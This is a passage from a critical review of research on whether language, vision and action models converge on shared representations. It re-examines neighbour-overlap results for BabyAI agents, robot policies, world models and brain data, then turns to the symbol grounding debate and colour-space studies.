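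The paper's figures for the main result are inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.70 to 0.73 for the next-word models and BLIP, while the table gives 0.66 to 0.70. The discussion gives 0.49 to 0.67 for the language and vision-language models, which excludes the table's highest score and its two lowest. The discussion also describes the agent's alignment with LLaMA and Qwen as comparable to the alignment among language models, although 0.70 is clearly below 0.83. These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern, but they make the second decimal place unreliable.

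Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, ranks the models differently. It was 0.75 to 0.80 for the next-word models, which is still large, since unrelated spaces would score close to 1. BLIP and BERT were above 0.85, and CLIP was near the random level. BLIP does as well as the language models on neighbours but much worse on Procrustes distance.

Milano and Nolfi find the result striking because the training objectives have so little in common. Behavioural cloning does not reward the agent for imitating the statistics of English, yet all ten agents ended up with similar overlaps. They conclude that language, vision and action converge on a partly shared organisation of meaning. They also expect practical benefits, such as using a language model to give a robot controller a head start. *Minimizing learning experiences in embodied agents language and action learning*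 (Milano and Nolfi, 2025) supports this view with an earlier experiment, which found that agents need far fewer examples if they can extract knowledge from the distributional properties of their data.

### A shared grouping is enough to produce these scores

The most revealing result is in the table's first column, where an overlap of 0.05 at $k=1$ means that the agent and Qwen had the same nearest neighbour for only five or six of the 108 sentences. That is several times the chance level of 1/107, but it seems too low for the two models to organise meaning in the same way in detail.

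A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how little agreement the other columns require. Suppose two models sort the sentences into the same groups but order the sentences within each group independently. Each sentence has $g$ companions in its group. As long as $k$ is no larger than $g$, each model's $k$ nearest neighbours are a random selection from these companions, so any neighbour in one model's list has a probability of $k/g$ of being in the other's. The expected overlap is therefore

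$$\text{overlap} = \frac{k}{g}.$$

With $g = 21$, this comes very close to the measured scores at all four values of $k$:

| | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Qwen, measured | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Shared groups, 21 companions | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Shared groups, 17 companions | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Unrelated models | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

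The value $g = 21$ was chosen to fit, and no natural division of the vocabulary gives exactly that number. Each instruction shares its action phrase with 17 others, its colour with 17 and its object with 35. It shares its task with 17, 35 or 53 others. But the groups need not match perfectly. If two models shared a grouping by action phrase for 77% of the sentences and agreed only by chance on the rest, the expected scores would be the same as for $g = 21$.

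The shape of the curve matters more than the exact size of the groups. We would expect agreement on groups alone to make overlap grow in proportion to $k$. Finer agreement would raise the scores at small $k$ relative to those at large $k$. For the three next-word models, $k$ divided by the score is always between 19 and 24, so overlap is roughly proportional to $k$. BLIP has a slight excess at $k=1$, but scores at that level vary widely between agents.

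The permutation test can't detect the difference because shuffling all 108 sentences also breaks up the groups. Detecting it would require shuffling within groups, for example among sentences with the same action phrase.

The same problem affects the comparison with the language models' agreement among themselves. Milano and Nolfi report this agreement only for $k=15$, where two models that shared only the groups of 18 sentences with the same action phrase would already reach 0.88, in the middle of the range from 0.83 to 0.93. The language models probably agree on finer details too, but testing this would require a smaller $k$.

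Milano and Nolfi call precision-at-$k$ a conservative measure, citing Li and colleagues. It was conservative in Li and colleagues' study, where random guessing put the right name for a concept among the nearest 100 only about 0.15% of the time. In Milano and Nolfi's study, with 15 neighbours among 107 candidates, chance gives 14%. The measures also differ, since Li and colleagues counted correct names while Milano and Nolfi counted shared neighbours.

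However, in a vocabulary this symmetrical, many questions about which instructions are more similar have no right answer. Nothing about moving through a grid makes "go to the red ball" closer to "go to the green ball" than to "go to the blue ball", so disagreement about such pairs may be noise. The overlap between two of the ten agents would be a natural baseline. If separately trained agents agree on only 5% of nearest neighbours, the agreement with Qwen is as high as it could be. Milano and Nolfi don't report this comparison, although they had already trained the agents needed for it.

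For synonyms, however, the task does determine which instructions belong together. "Go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball" call for the same behaviour, and so do the three phrases for keeping away. If the agent and a language model both placed every approach and avoidance instruction nearest to a synonym, they would agree on all 36 approach instructions, which have one synonym each, and on about half of the 54 avoidance instructions, which have two. Even with no agreement on "pick up", the overlap at $k=1$ would be $63/108$, or 0.58. The measured overlap is 0.05, so for most instructions at least one of the two models has a nearest neighbour with a different meaning.

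Either model could plausibly be responsible, and the scores don't show which. The agent responds to synonyms alike, but a later part of the network could be removing the difference between them. Representations learned from text often place opposites close together because they occur in similar contexts. *Word2vec to behavior* (Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues, 2019) used word vectors to command robots. In those vectors, "forward" and "backward" had a cosine similarity of 0.42, higher than the 0.38 for "stop" and "suspend".

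### Every model read the same sentences

Milano and Nolfi used only the text encoders of CLIP and BLIP, so no image entered the comparison. Here "vision", like "action", describes only how a text encoder was trained. The 0.70 therefore can't be compared with the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found between images and captions. The 0.16 also came from the closest 1% of the other inputs, while the 0.70 came from the closest 14%.

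The agent and the language models receive the same sentences, so shared wording alone could make their representations similar. Each instruction has three parts and shares two of them with 12 of the other 107 instructions. If two models only counted shared parts and broke ties at random, their expected overlap would be 0.08, 0.42, 0.83 and 0.81 at the four values of $k$, which is higher than any of the agent's scores. Crude word matching could therefore account for more agreement than Milano and Nolfi found, so the agent and the language models must either weight the parts differently or also respond to something else.

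Real language models depend surprisingly heavily on shared words. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. They counted how often the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Errors persisted through all layers, both in plain language models and in those tuned to follow instructions. Models trained specifically to represent sentence meaning still struggled when only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation had changed. Almost all BabyAI instructions are sentences of this kind.

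BERT's low score may be due to how its sentence vectors were computed. Milano and Nolfi describe two methods in different places: averaging the vectors of all the words, and taking the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence. *Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (Lin and Smith, 2019) compared 21 ways of representing sentences by the same kind of neighbour overlap, using about eight million news sentences. BERT's marker vectors had little in common with the other representations, while its averaged vectors overlapped with them more. If Milano and Nolfi used the marker vector, BERT's low score may have nothing to do with how BERT learned.

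Training on images can't fully explain CLIP's low score, since BLIP also learned from images and did much better. CLIP may not represent the action phrase strongly enough. According to *Verbs in Action* (2023), video-language models based on CLIP rely heavily on nouns and have a limited understanding of verbs. Each BabyAI instruction names the same object in the same colour as exactly five others. If those five are its nearest neighbours in CLIP, while its neighbours in the agent tend to share its action, the overlap at $k=5$ should be very low. It is at chance level there and rises only at larger $k$. But the paper reporting these overlaps doesn't list the neighbours, so this explanation remains a guess.

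### Which controls would help?

The easiest control is to run the 108 sentences through the agent's text branch before any training, because untrained networks can have very similar representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the untrained versions shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours with each other, against 44% for the trained versions. Usama and Chang attribute this to similarities in design, though similarities among the problems could also contribute. In a different test, *No Training Required* (2019) found that random sentence encoders built on pretrained word vectors were strong baselines for classifying sentences.

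The paper is unclear about how the agent's word vectors start out, which affects what an untrained version of the agent would score. Some passages describe the initial vectors as identical, but another calls them "identity vectors", which would normally mean a different vector for each word. If they are identical, the network can distinguish "red" from "blue" only after training. If each word has its own vector, instructions that share words may be close together from the start.

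A shared-word baseline would address the same worry from the other side. Build a similarity matrix $K^0$ from nothing but the words that each pair of instructions has in common, and check how well it matches the language models. Researchers could also remove its influence before comparing two models, with a method that Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, developed for similarities among input images. They subtract the best-fitting multiple of the input's similarity matrix from that of each network:

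$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0.$$

In a demonstration on 20 images, the first layers of two networks with randomly disturbed weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for two properly trained networks. After the correction, the trained networks scored higher, as they should, at 0.72 against 0.43. It is unclear how much of the BabyAI agent's overlap with Qwen would remain after the same correction.

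All the instructions in the comparison were also in the training data, so new instructions would test whether the agent has learned a structure or 108 separate cases. Milano and Nolfi could leave some combinations out of training, such as "avoid the purple key", and then check whether the agent obeys them and where it places them. Matthews and colleagues went further. They trained simulated robots on five commands, including three synonyms for stopping, and then tested them on a fourth synonym the robots had never received. As a control, they scrambled the numbers within each word's vector, which destroys the similarities between words but still lets a robot memorise its commands. In four of the six robot designs, robots with intact vectors moved less in response to the new word than those with scrambled ones.

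This test can't be applied directly to Milano and Nolfi's agent, because those robots' word vectors came from text, while the agent has no useful vector for a word outside its training. A pretrained encoder would supply one. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) used BERT in this way so that an agent trained on template commands could follow instructions in people's own words. But an agent that starts with a language model's representations can't provide independent evidence that learning to act produces them.

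The most informative control would compare instructions by the behaviour they produce. An experimenter would place the agent in a fixed position in a fixed room, give it each of the 108 instructions in turn and record the probabilities of its six moves. Repeating this in many rooms would yield a similarity matrix based entirely on what the agent does. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) uses a related probe for robots, varying the instruction while holding the robot and the scene fixed, on the grounds that the geometry of a representation doesn't establish whether it is informative for controlling the robot.

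Such a matrix would look quite different from one based on words. "Go to the red ball" and "pick up the red ball" require the same moves until the agent reaches the ball, but "escape from the red ball" requires roughly the opposite moves from the first step. If a language model matched this pattern better than a count of shared words does, it would have something in common with the agent beyond the wording of the instructions.

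Milano and Nolfi acknowledge that the instructions are simple and use a closed vocabulary, that the agent learned in a single, highly simplified world with discrete actions, and that geometric measures don't test whether two representations do the same job. They ask readers to take the result as evidence of a shared organisation, not of identical grounding or understanding. Even so, that organisation may be no finer than a few groups of similar sentences, and it may come from the words themselves.

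## What do robot policies and world models add?

The BabyAI comparison can't separate the effect of learning to act from the effect of shared wording, because every model read the same sentences. Studies from 2025 and 2026 bring in video, simulated physics and recorded robot movements. In each of them, however, the two sides of the comparison have something in common from the start that could make them similar:

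| What is compared | What the two sides share from the start |
|---|---|
| A network that recognises actions and one that performs them | The instructions |
| World models built on different image encoders | The environment, the actions, the objective and most of the design |
| A robot policy and the vision-language model it came from | The starting weights |
| A model's features and recorded arm movements | The scene and, for robot policies, training on such movements |
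| AI models and the brains of people playing a game | The images on the screen |

### Watching an action and performing it

Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, looked for a counterpart in two separately trained networks. The first, ViCLIP, is a video model that they fine-tuned to match videos of a simulated robot arm with the instructions the arm was following. The second, ARP, is a policy that controls the arm by predicting where the gripper should go next, given camera images and an instruction. The data covered 18 tasks in 249 variants, such as opening the top drawer or stacking two maroon blocks.

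The researchers froze both networks and trained only two linear maps, which send the video model's vectors and the policy's vectors into a common space as $z_u$ and $z_e$. For each matching pair $i$, training minimised

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_u^{(i)}, z_e^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_u^{(i)}, z_e^{(j)})/\tau\big)},$$

together with the same expression with the two networks exchanged. This is a contrastive objective like CLIP's, where sim is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature. A video and a policy state counted as a matching pair if they had the same instruction, even if they came from different episodes. The alignment score was the share of held-out items whose nearest vector from the other network was the right one.

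This score rose quickly early in training and ended above 60%. Zhu and colleagues don't report a chance level, but with one candidate for each of the 249 variants, guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time. They suggest that both networks converge on the reality behind the actions.

A simpler explanation could be that both networks encode the instruction. The policy receives it as an input, and fine-tuning trained the video model to recognise it from the video. If both vectors encode the instruction, two linear maps can match them even if they share no other information. The rise during training doesn't rule this out, because a policy has to learn to preserve information about the instruction up to its last layer. Matching videos with policy states among episodes that all have the same instruction would better test whether the networks represent the movement itself in similar ways.

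Alignment was also significantly higher for samples that a network got right than for samples it got wrong. Zhu and colleagues used equal numbers of each, but the two groups may have had different mixes of tasks. The fine-tuned video model recognised every video of drawer opening, which has three variants, but only 39% of the videos of block stacking, which has 60. Failures may come more often from tasks whose variants are hard to tell apart, and this alone would lower their matching score.

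A further experiment trained the two networks together and rewarded them for aligning. Recognition accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, and the policy's success rate from 85.3% to 88.8%. Pairing a video with the policy's state from the same episode generally helped no more than pairing it with a state from another episode that had the same instruction. The useful shared information therefore seems to be the goal rather than the particular movement.

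### World models that learn the same environment

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. An agent can use one to plan, by trying out actions in the model before taking them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether world models with different visual systems become alike when they learn the same environment. In their design, a frozen encoder turns each image into features $z_t$. A six-layer transformer, the predictor $\psi$, then learns to predict the next features from the earlier features and actions:

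$$\min_{\psi}\ \big\|\psi(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

They trained predictors on seven encoders: four sizes of DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned from captioned images; MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images; and ResNet18, a convolutional network. The five simulated environments were two navigation tasks, a pushing task, one with a rope and one with a pile of granules. They chose the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2, after ten passes through the data, as the reference because it planned best overall.

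The paper shows the neighbour overlap with this reference only as curves. The other DINOv2 predictors had the highest overlap from early on. The SigLIP and MAE predictors started lower but moved clearly toward the reference in most environments, while the ResNet predictor stayed lowest.

Some of this overlap could come from the encoders, so the researchers also compared the raw encoder features. Overlap between models was usually lower in the predictors after one pass than in the encoders, and it often rose again by the tenth pass. The predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders during that rise, so it came from what the predictors learned. But they all had the same design, learned from the same trajectories and received the same actions, all of which could have made them more alike. Between about 20 and 50 passes, overlap rose, levelled off or fell, depending on the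 model and the environment.

Overlap did not follow planning ability either. In PointMaze, a navigation task, the predictors on the three larger DINOv2 encoders succeeded 72% to 74% of the time and the ResNet predictor 76%, although their overlap with the reference was at opposite extremes. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute ResNet's gap in overlap to architecture. But they tested only one convolutional encoder, and it led to the worst planning in the other four environments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of encoder quality.

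They also stitched predictors together, taking the first three layers from one and the last three from another. These are the planning success rates, with the unstitched models at the top:

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 | 100% | 90% |
| SigLIP | SigLIP | 100% | 86% |
| MAE | MAE | 88% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
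| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Every combination works fairly well in PointMaze, but in Wall, the other navigation task, combinations of MAE's first half with another model's second half fail almost completely. The same first half supports 56% success when MAE's own second half follows it, so it seems to contain the information that planning needs, but in a form that the other models can't use. Li, Ma and colleagues suggest that MAE's first half lacks this information, which can't be the whole explanation given the 56% result.

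The successes are weak evidence too, because the connecting maps, one at the join and one at the output, were nonlinear. Repeating the test with an untrained first half would show how much the maps contributed to the successes. The paper's retention score also sets a low bar, because it divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two models' own rates. If two models each succeed half the time, a stitched model that succeeds a quarter of the time gets a perfect score.

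None of these predictors takes text as input or outputs an action. The study therefore shows that image-based networks can become more alike when they learn to predict the effects of the same actions, a much narrower result than convergence between action and language.

### Robot policies inherit their alignment

Vision-language-action models combine all three modalities. Developers build them by taking a vision-language model, which already connects images with text, and training it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. If the finished policy represents instructions as a language model does, that similarity may predate the robot training, so how it changed during that training is more informative.

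Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, measured this change with CKA. They compared each layer $l$ before and after a stage of training and averaged over all layers:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \mathrm{CKA}\big(H_l^{\text{before}}, H_l^{\text{after}}\big).$$

Robot training changed the representations of text most in the policy π0.5, but in OpenVLA it mainly changed those of images and of images and text combined. Shi, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they computed no shuffled baseline and that the scores depend on the dataset and on how they averaged the token vectors. For a sense of scale, *ALPS* (2026) compares image encoders before and after they were refined for use in world models, and reports a linear CKA of 0.74 for SigLIP 2 and 0.59 for CLIP.

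A policy can also keep a representation without using it much. Shi, Ren and colleagues blocked the policies from accessing parts of the input as they generated movements. π0.5 failed almost every task without access to the image. Without access to the text, it still succeeded 96% to 99% of the time on three of four task sets, but only 39% of the time on the fourth, which has longer tasks. The instruction could still have influenced the movements through the image vectors, which had mixed with the text at an earlier stage.

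Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, tested more directly whether robot training brings a policy closer to language. They followed π0, an earlier policy in the same series, through 30,000 steps of training on simulated tasks. At each of seven checkpoints, they trained small maps to match the policy's action vectors with a separate text encoder's vectors for the instructions, then tested the maps on eight held-out tasks. Matching accuracy was 62.7% before this training. It then dropped sharply, partly recovered and declined again. How far 62.7% is above chance depends on the number of candidate tasks, because guessing would give 12.5% accuracy with all eight but 50% with two.

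Success on the training tasks rose almost steadily as the policy became less similar to the text encoder, which is the opposite of what a simple convergence claim predicts. On altered versions of the tasks, however, success rose and fell with alignment (rank correlation 0.943). With six checkpoints, the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring checkpoints, but checkpoints from a single training run are not independent observations. The pattern fits the multitask hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, since a network trained on a narrow set of tasks can lose structure that only a wider range of tasks requires.

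Other studies found that robot training damages inherited structure. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) examined the loss using visualisations and maps of the model's attention. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) counteracts the damage by tying the policy to a frozen copy of the original model. Xu and colleagues instead reward alignment with a text encoder during training, which raised π0's average success from 36.1% to 43.8% on one simulated benchmark. Preserving links to language therefore seems useful for robots, but researchers would have less need to protect these links if learning to act produced them by itself.

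### Do action codes keep the distinctions that verbs make?

Many robot policies choose movements from a fixed vocabulary of action codes, much as a language model chooses tokens. Designers of these codes usually aim only to reproduce the original movements accurately. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) asked whether such codes preserve the differences between actions such as pushing and sweeping.

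They used 27,271 recordings of a real robot arm, with instructions that covered 17 verbs. To estimate how much a source $X$ reveals about the verb $Y$, they calculated

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the verb in bits and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for a classifier that receives $X$. The first and last images of an episode added 0.282 bits to what the movement revealed, while the movement added only 0.059 bits to what the images revealed. Since the movement alone carried about 1.26 bits, roughly 95% of its information about the verb was also available from the images. Movement, vision and language therefore do have common structure in the data, which networks could in principle discover.

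Networks that learn only to reproduce movements don't necessarily preserve information about verbs. All three standard types of code lost some of it, generally more under stronger compression. One type comes from a VQ-VAE, a network that compresses movements and reconstructs them. It learned without images or text, so its codes are closer to a pure action representation than anything else in these studies. A verb classifier scored 37 with these codes and 53 with the original movements, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives every verb equal weight. Some loss is inevitable in compression, but the network didn't tend to keep verb distinctions over others that matter less to people.

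The researchers' remedy, SALT, also trains the same network to produce codes from which a frozen language model can reproduce the instruction. In simulation, a policy with SALT codes succeeded in 71.9% of 96 trials, compared with 42.7% for the original VQ-VAE codes and 31.2% for FAST, a widely known frequency-based alternative. One SALT code for turning also covered the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes a turn without using the verb. However, the classifier's score rose only from 37 to 39, and Li, Jangir and colleagues say they have not established why the policy improved so much. The result shows that codes shaped by language can help a robot, but the alignment came from the language model.

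### Do better models match the structure of movement?

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared models with recorded robot movements instead of with other networks. For each episode, the model turned one image and the instruction into a vector. The study then used a variant of CKNNA with ten neighbours to test whether episodes with similar vectors also had similar robot arm paths over the steps after the image.

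Two arms can make the same movement at different speeds. The researchers therefore measured the distance between paths with dynamic time warping, which lets one path wait while the other catches up. If $c(i,j)$ is the distance between point $i$ of one path and point $j$ of the other, the method fills a table according to

$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

and takes the last cell as the result. For example, an arm that passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and one that passes through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 have a distance of zero.

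Models with higher alignment controlled robots better:

| Models | Number | Correlation with task success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 12 | 0.72 |
| Vision-language models before robot training | 8 | 0.68 |
| Policies built on video generators | 6 | 0.72 |
| Policies on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |

The result is unsurprising for the first group, because training on demonstrations rewards a model for connecting images and instructions with the right movements. The second group is more relevant to convergence. These models had no robot training when Xie and colleagues measured their alignment, yet the better-aligned ones later became better policies. The group's scores on questions about images barely correlated with later success (−0.15).

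The samples are small, though. The paper's p-values for the last three groups are between 0.03 and 0.054, but these are one-tailed, and none would be below 0.05 in a two-tailed test. An image also shows the arm's starting position, which limits where the arm can go next. Comparing episodes by starting position alone would show how much of the alignment it can explain.

### A comparison with the brain

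Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, used models' activations to predict the brain activity of 32 people playing simple video games. They compared vision-language models with action models that other developers fine-tuned from a vision-language model to operate computer interfaces. In the main pair, the two models predicted brain activity about equally well, with average correlations across the cortex of only 0.047 and 0.045.

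The two models differed in what they captured. In the vision-language model, instructions focused on choosing an action and instructions focused on reasoning made similar separate contributions to the explained variance (12% and 10%). In the action model, the contributions were 26% and −8%. A negative share means that adding those features made predictions worse, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The models' equal scores are also weak evidence of convergence, since the action model inherits most of its structure from the vision-language model.

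One agent in the study had learned purely by playing, and it predicted brain activity much worse (0.005). But its score was based only on how often it chose each action, not on its internal activations, so the score is weak evidence of how the agent represented the game.

### Why action is hard to test

Researchers can compare many models on the same collections of captioned images, which are plentiful, but there is no standard equivalent for action. The studies above pair a video with a policy state, an instruction with an action vector, or an image with a path, and each pairing tests a different kind of agreement. Many different movements can also carry out the same instruction, so pairing by instruction can at best detect agreement about goals.

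A robot's movements depend on its body. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) gives each robot its own observation and action spaces, without assuming that these correspond across robots. According to *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), engineers commonly define these correspondences by hand, for example by describing movements by gripper position instead of joint angles. This choice can change which movements count as similar. Two arms reaching for a cup, one with its elbow up and the other with its elbow down, may move their grippers along the same path with very different joint angles.

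For three policies that control two arms, Xie and colleagues found that the correlation between alignment and success was 0.999 with two-armed recordings but 0.246 with one-armed ones. They take the drop as a sign that their measure works. If the drop held up, it would also suggest that the structure these models share with movement is specific to a body, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge on a single representation of reality. But three models are too few to support either conclusion, since three unrelated pairs of numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.7 about half the time.

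The robot's task also affects alignment. A robot that only pushes things aside can treat a mug and a tin alike, but one that pours drinks has to distinguish them. Low alignment with a language model may mean only that the robot's tasks never required the distinctions that language makes.

Finally, behaviour takes time, so researchers must decide how long a stretch of movement to compare and whether speed counts. Time warping ignores speed and therefore misses the difference between closing a door and slamming it. Because consecutive moments in one episode are nearly identical, any two networks will tend to make them neighbours. Researchers can avoid this by taking one moment per episode or by requiring neighbours to come from different episodes.

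A policy would provide independent evidence only if it learned from scratch, with goals given as target states instead of sentences, and without an image encoder trained on photographs that people had chosen or labelled. People could describe its behaviour afterwards, and researchers could compare its activations with a text model's vectors for those descriptions. They could then shuffle the descriptions only among episodes with the same verb, to test whether the similarity between the policy and the text model reflects anything more specific than the kind of action.

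## Would shared structure mean that language models are grounded?

If a policy trained from scratch were found to arrange its goals just as a language model arranges descriptions of them, would the language model's word "red" be about red things? Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the things it is about, and philosophers argued over how a machine could have it long before anyone measured representational alignment.

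### Symbols defined by other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 with a thought experiment. A learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never gets from the characters to the things they stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of the time were in the same position, because they manipulated symbols by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. The meaning of their output came from the people who interpreted it.

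Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of words to perception, through the sensory features that distinguish one category from another. After that, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) quotes him, the rest of the language "can be generated by symbol composition alone". For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. Harnad expected neural networks to supply the perceptual part. But a network that learns only from text has the same problem as the dictionary reader, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Although it computes with vectors instead of symbols, the vectors reflect only how words occur with other words.

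Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, used this to argue that language models can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey, and text supplies only the expressions. In their example, two people on separate islands chat by telegraph, and an octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics. In time it can predict one person's replies so well that it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but it has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it can't follow instructions for building a coconut catapult or pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with a few sticks, the octopus should fail to give a useful answer, exposing the deception.

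The prediction about behaviour has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. They therefore suppose that the octopus answers everything well, and ask whether its word "coconut" would be about coconuts even then.

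### The argument from alignment

Research on alignment seems to offer a way to answer yes:

1. Networks that learn from perception or action have grounded representations, because the world shaped their structure.
2. Networks that learn only from text end up with the same structure.
3. Therefore their representations are grounded too.

Li, Kementchedjhieva, Anders Søgaard and colleagues came close to this argument when they compared vision and language models. They think Bender and Koller assume that the two kinds of model have unrelated representations. They argue that if the structures are similar, a simple linear map is enough to connect words with what they refer to. If the models also learned independently, they see the similarity as strong evidence that language models have at least some ability to connect to the world. Huh and colleagues likewise inferred that language models would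 have some grounding in vision without training on images.

The octopus example shows the appeal of this idea. If the octopus found a crate of unlabelled photographs from the islands, and its arrangement of words matched the arrangement of the photographs closely enough, it could work out which pictures show coconuts without being told.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding", for which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses. People call a word grounded when it is connected to other words, to sensory or motor representations, to a store of facts, to what a conversation partner takes it to mean, or to things in the world. Only the last, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem of a learner with only a dictionary, who can connect words only to other words. A similarity score compares representations with each other, so anyone who argues from similarity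 to referential grounding has to assume that the perceiving or acting network is already connected to things in the world.

### Does perception ground a network?

Vision and action networks may not be grounded either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people sense and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would richly link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick. But like a language model, it only learns to continue a record of other people's encounters with the world. If we have to ask what a language model's vectors are about, we have to ask the same of this network and of DINOv2, whose vector for a photograph of a dog could be about the dog, the photograph or a pattern of pixels.

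People can also learn this structure without perceiving it directly. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which people blind from birth knew a great deal about which colours are similar and what colours objects have. A blind person who says that blood is red is referring to the colour, despite never having seen it.

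People also seem able to talk about the same things without closely matching structures. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen by similarity and, in a separate session, to arrange the photographs' captions. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78 when averaged over everyone, but only 0.16 between individual arrangements. Much of that difference must be noise, but even if people's structures do differ, they presumably all use "dog" for dogs. The 0.78 also isn't evidence of what can be learned from text alone, since the people who arranged the captions were sighted.

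### What does text alone teach about colour?

Colour is a good way to test whether text-only models share the structure of perception, because the structure of perceived colour is well known. CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space (lightness, red–green and blue–yellow) in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

Abdou and colleagues used data in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They kept the 18 most common names and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the samples people gave that name. They took vectors for the same names from three language models, for instance by averaging over hundreds of sentences like "the skirt is red". They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the similarities between names in CIELAB with those in each model.

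When the colour names were placed in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA, a model of similar design, scored between 0.23 and 0.26. A score of 0.24 means that the model and CIELAB agree about 62% of the time on which of two colours is more like a third, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so it isn't chance. The correlation also grew with model size, from 0.08 for the smallest BERT to 0.24 for the largest. But the agreement was mainly about which colours cluster together, such as violet with purple, lavender and pink, and not about the order within each cluster. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23.

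The result of a second test in the same paper looks far more impressive, but much of it could probably come from how people named the colours. A linear map from the language models' vectors to CIELAB explained about three quarters of the variance, after subtracting what the same kind of map achieved with shuffled colours. The vector for each colour sample is a blend of the vectors of all the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. Samples that look alike get similar blends, so the map could probably recover much of CIELAB even if the 18 words had random vectors. Simple counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well as the language models, at 0.70 to 0.72.

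Newer models also match CIELAB only weakly. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested five text-only models with two to nine billion parameters. On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the CKA with CIELAB was 0.20 to 0.26 at the best layer and 0.08 to 0.17 at the last. For three of the models, the best layer was the input embedding, before the model processes the words in context. CKA peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour word ("bright red") and at 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one ("dull teal"). A model can still encode information about colour when its score is low. A linear classifier could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy from one layer of Mistral.

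The same models' arrangements of colours agreed better between languages, with a CKA of 0.60 to 0.71 at the input. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a partly universal way of talking about colour, with little perceptual structure behind it. The real contrast is probably smaller, because the chance level of standard CKA can be much higher between two language layers than between a language layer and a three-dimensional colour space. The reported scores also rose and fell with the effective number of directions in a layer (correlations of 0.76 to almost 1), as they would if the chance level were inflated.

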